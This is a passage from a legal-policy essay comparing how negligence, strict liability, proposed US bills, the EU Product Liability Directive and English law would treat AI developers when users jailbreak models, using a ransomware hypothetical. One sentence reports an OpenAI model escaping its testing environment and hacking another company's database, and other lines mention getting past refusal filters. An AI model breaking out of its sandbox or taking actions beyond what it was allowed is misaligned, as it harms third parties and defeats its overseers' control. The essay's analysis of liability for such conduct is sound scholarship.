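Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans and undergo outside audits, with civil penalties for violations. In May 2026 OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support SB 3444's liability shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a bill that began as SB 3261. SB 3444 never left committee, and its last recorded action came on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, 2026). ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker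 signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported that the governor signed SB 315 in July. The law requires risk frameworks and yearly independent audits.

### Benefits the developer doesn't earn

Ramakrishnan favors negligence over strict liability mainly because some of a model's benefits go to people other than the developer. A model that teaches programming well enough for one novice to use it to steal may also train thousands of honest programmers, and the developer earns only a fraction of what their skills are worth. Strict liability would still make the developer pay for all of the harm.

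Suppose a model's ability to repair code is worth $50 million a year to society, but the developer earns only $5 million a year from it. Even with a reasonable filter, criminals use the ability to do $10 million of damage a year, so society is still $40 million better off with it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that damage, loses $5 million a year, and will probably remove the ability. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for crimes that a reasonable filter would have missed, so it can keep the ability.

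In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack, and the English court held that a machine whose profits can't pay for its damage "ought to be suppressed". That makes sense when the owner receives most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan's counterexample is vaccines, which save many lives, though liability has probably driven some of them from the market. Strict liability could also change a model's behaviour without driving it from the market. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, its chatbot might refuse to tell worried parents the safe dose of a common medicine.

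Weil would use grants, tax credits or prizes to support the kinds of AI development that produce these benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about a particular ability. A developer that receives $20 million whether or not its model repairs code still loses $5 million by letting it do so. Only a subsidy tied to code repair would work, and officials would have to price an enormous number of other abilities too. This argument seems right for everyday abilities but is less convincing for designing new pathogens, because the public gains little from giving everyone that ability.

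### Abnormally dangerous abilities

A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for harm from such abnormally dangerous abilities. Weil thinks negligence can't properly cover this harm, because a victim can't name a missing precaution if nobody knows how to prevent it. Negligence also misses some risks from driving. A lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court would hardly call that careless. Strict liability would give the driver a reason to weigh the scenery against the risk.

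Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground, and the House of Lords ruled for the club because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people shouldn't play there at all. These cases show that negligence can cover the decision to release a model, though they don't show that judges will often be willing to find that decision negligent.

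It is also hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. They differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a jury in a negligence case would consider anyway. The third Restatement excludes activities in common use, so a dangerous ability could stop counting as abnormally dangerous as more companies offered it. A legislature could remove that limit, but it would still have to define which abilities count. The model in the clinic case used an ordinary ability, since fixing the code in ransomware is much like fixing the code in a student's homework.

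### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability can also work badly when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth $5 billion whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The company can buy one of three sets of safety measures. Under strict liability, its expected cost is the price of the measures plus $5 billion multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe. Society's expected cost is the same price plus the full $200 billion multiplied by that probability.

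| Measures | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic measures. Under negligence, it will choose the advanced measures if courts accept them as reasonable care, because it can then spend $50 million on them and owe no damages.

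But the same figures show a limit to Ramakrishnan's argument. If courts required the comprehensive measures, a purely self-interested company would choose to be careless, because complying would cost $200 million, while buying only the basic measures and risking bankruptcy would cost $60 million.

For large harms, Weil would require insurance and allow punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had money. An insurer covering the whole $200 billion would charge a company with comprehensive safety measures so much less that adopting them would be the cheapest choice. But few insurers could pay such a claim or price the risk of such a general tool. Regulators may have to require safety measures directly for catastrophes on this scale. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before release.

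### How the American bills treat a criminal user

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute published model bills for state legislatures to adopt. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, including 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. It has no exception for a user's crime, although a developer could still dispute whether its model "caused" the harm. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

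The bill adds up deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so separate attacks can together count as a catastrophe. The clinic's patient might have a strict liability claim if she was the 500th person substantially injured that year, but not if she was the 499th. Adding up injuries is a sensible way to measure the total danger from a company's models, but an odd way to decide whether one patient gets compensation.

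The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the Future of Life Institute's other bill, would help her more. It would settle that an advanced model is a product. In deciding whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaking. The developer would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could hold missing records against it. She would still have to prove proximate cause.

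The original developer would not be liable for harm caused by someone else's substantial changes to the model, unless it should have known that releasing the model would enable those changes. An open-weight developer therefore couldn't easily rely on this exception when a user trains away the model's refusals, because the practice is well known in the industry.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (AI LEAD Act) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The bill is still only a proposal. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court for careless design. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The clinic's patient could use that wording to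 argue that extortion is a foreseeable misuse.

The AI LEAD Act also treats someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes as a "deployer". A deployer who intentionally misuses the system is liable if the misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm. The clinic developer might argue that if the man's misuse was *the* proximate cause, the model's design was not a proximate cause. But the patient has the better argument, because the bill also covers harm that a developer and a deployer both contributed to, and makes each liable for the portion that its own conduct caused. If the man had no money, the patient might never collect his portion, because the bill makes a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer but not the reverse.

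### When the model acts on its own

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that Hashim and colleagues also covered, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The OpenAI model took such an action when it escaped its testing environment and hacked another company's database. No user had chosen that crime, so the developer couldn't argue that a user's free choice was a superseding cause or that the user would have found help elsewhere. It would also be hard to find anyone else who should pay.

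In the clinic case, the model did what the man asked, so a rule about unintended actions would not naturally cover the attack. The patient could argue that the developer didn't intend the help because it had trained the model to refuse. But almost every successful jailbreak would then count as unintended, and the rule would become strict liability for misuse. A clear law would specify whether the user's or the developer's intention matters.

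Some crimes would involve both user misuse and unintended action by the AI. Suppose the man told an AI agent to lock one clinic's files, and it also attacked a hospital he had never mentioned. The attack on the clinic would be user misuse, while the attack on the hospital would be at least partly an unintended action. A patient at the hospital might then have a strict liability claim, while the clinic's patient would still have to prove negligence.

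### Europe after the revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect in the product and a third party's act together caused the harm, a court cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability because of the third party. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity flaw. A manufacturer that pays could then try to recover some of the money from the wrongdoer.

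This rule would help the clinic's patient only after she had proved that the model was defective, which means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble says this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. Extortion is a very different kind of misuse. Her best argument is that a misuse filter exists to stop criminals, so one that regularly lets them through is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

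The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to some downloaded models.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let judges presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness caused its AI system's output. That presumption would have helped connect the clinic developer's poor filter to the repaired ransomware, but it wouldn't have shown that the man would have given up after a refusal. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each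 country's law.

### England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement applies existing English law to AI instead of proposing a new rule. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the taskforce concluded that an organisation generally can't be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool has no legal personality and so can't commit a wrong. The clinic's patient would therefore have to show that the developer itself was negligent. The clinic might be at fault too, but she couldn't rely on the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that remains responsible for a defective AI diagnostic tool, because the clinic didn't choose to use the man's ransomware.

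English courts rarely make one person pay for failing to prevent another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable, since they hadn't known about earlier attempts to start fires there. Defendants who create a danger or control the wrongdoer can owe a duty. The patient would argue that the developer created a danger by supplying the model, and the developer would reply that it supplied a useful service and that the man created the danger.

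### Two versions of the filter

Two versions of the clinic case show most clearly how the rules differ. In the first, the developer was careless about its filter, and a reasonable filter would have stopped the man and prevented the patient's injury. In the second, the filter met the standard of reasonable care, but the man got past it. The table assumes that the model's help was a but-for cause of the injury, and that the judge finds a duty of care wherever the patient sues in negligence.

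| Rule | Does the developer pay if the filter was careless? | And if the filter was reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's applications rule | Only if its chatbot counts as an application | No |
| Ball's certification | Not if it was certified | No |
| SB 3444 | Yes, in negligence | No |
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | No |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities | Yes, in negligence | Only if repairing ransomware counts as one |
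| *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* | Yes, in negligence | Only if the year's harm is catastrophic |
| *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* | Yes | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, but perhaps only its own portion | Possibly, under the strict liability clause |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, in negligence | Not unless the model's help counts as unintended |
| EU directive | Yes, if the court finds the model defective | Possibly, since care is not a complete defence |
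| England and Wales | Yes, in negligence | No |
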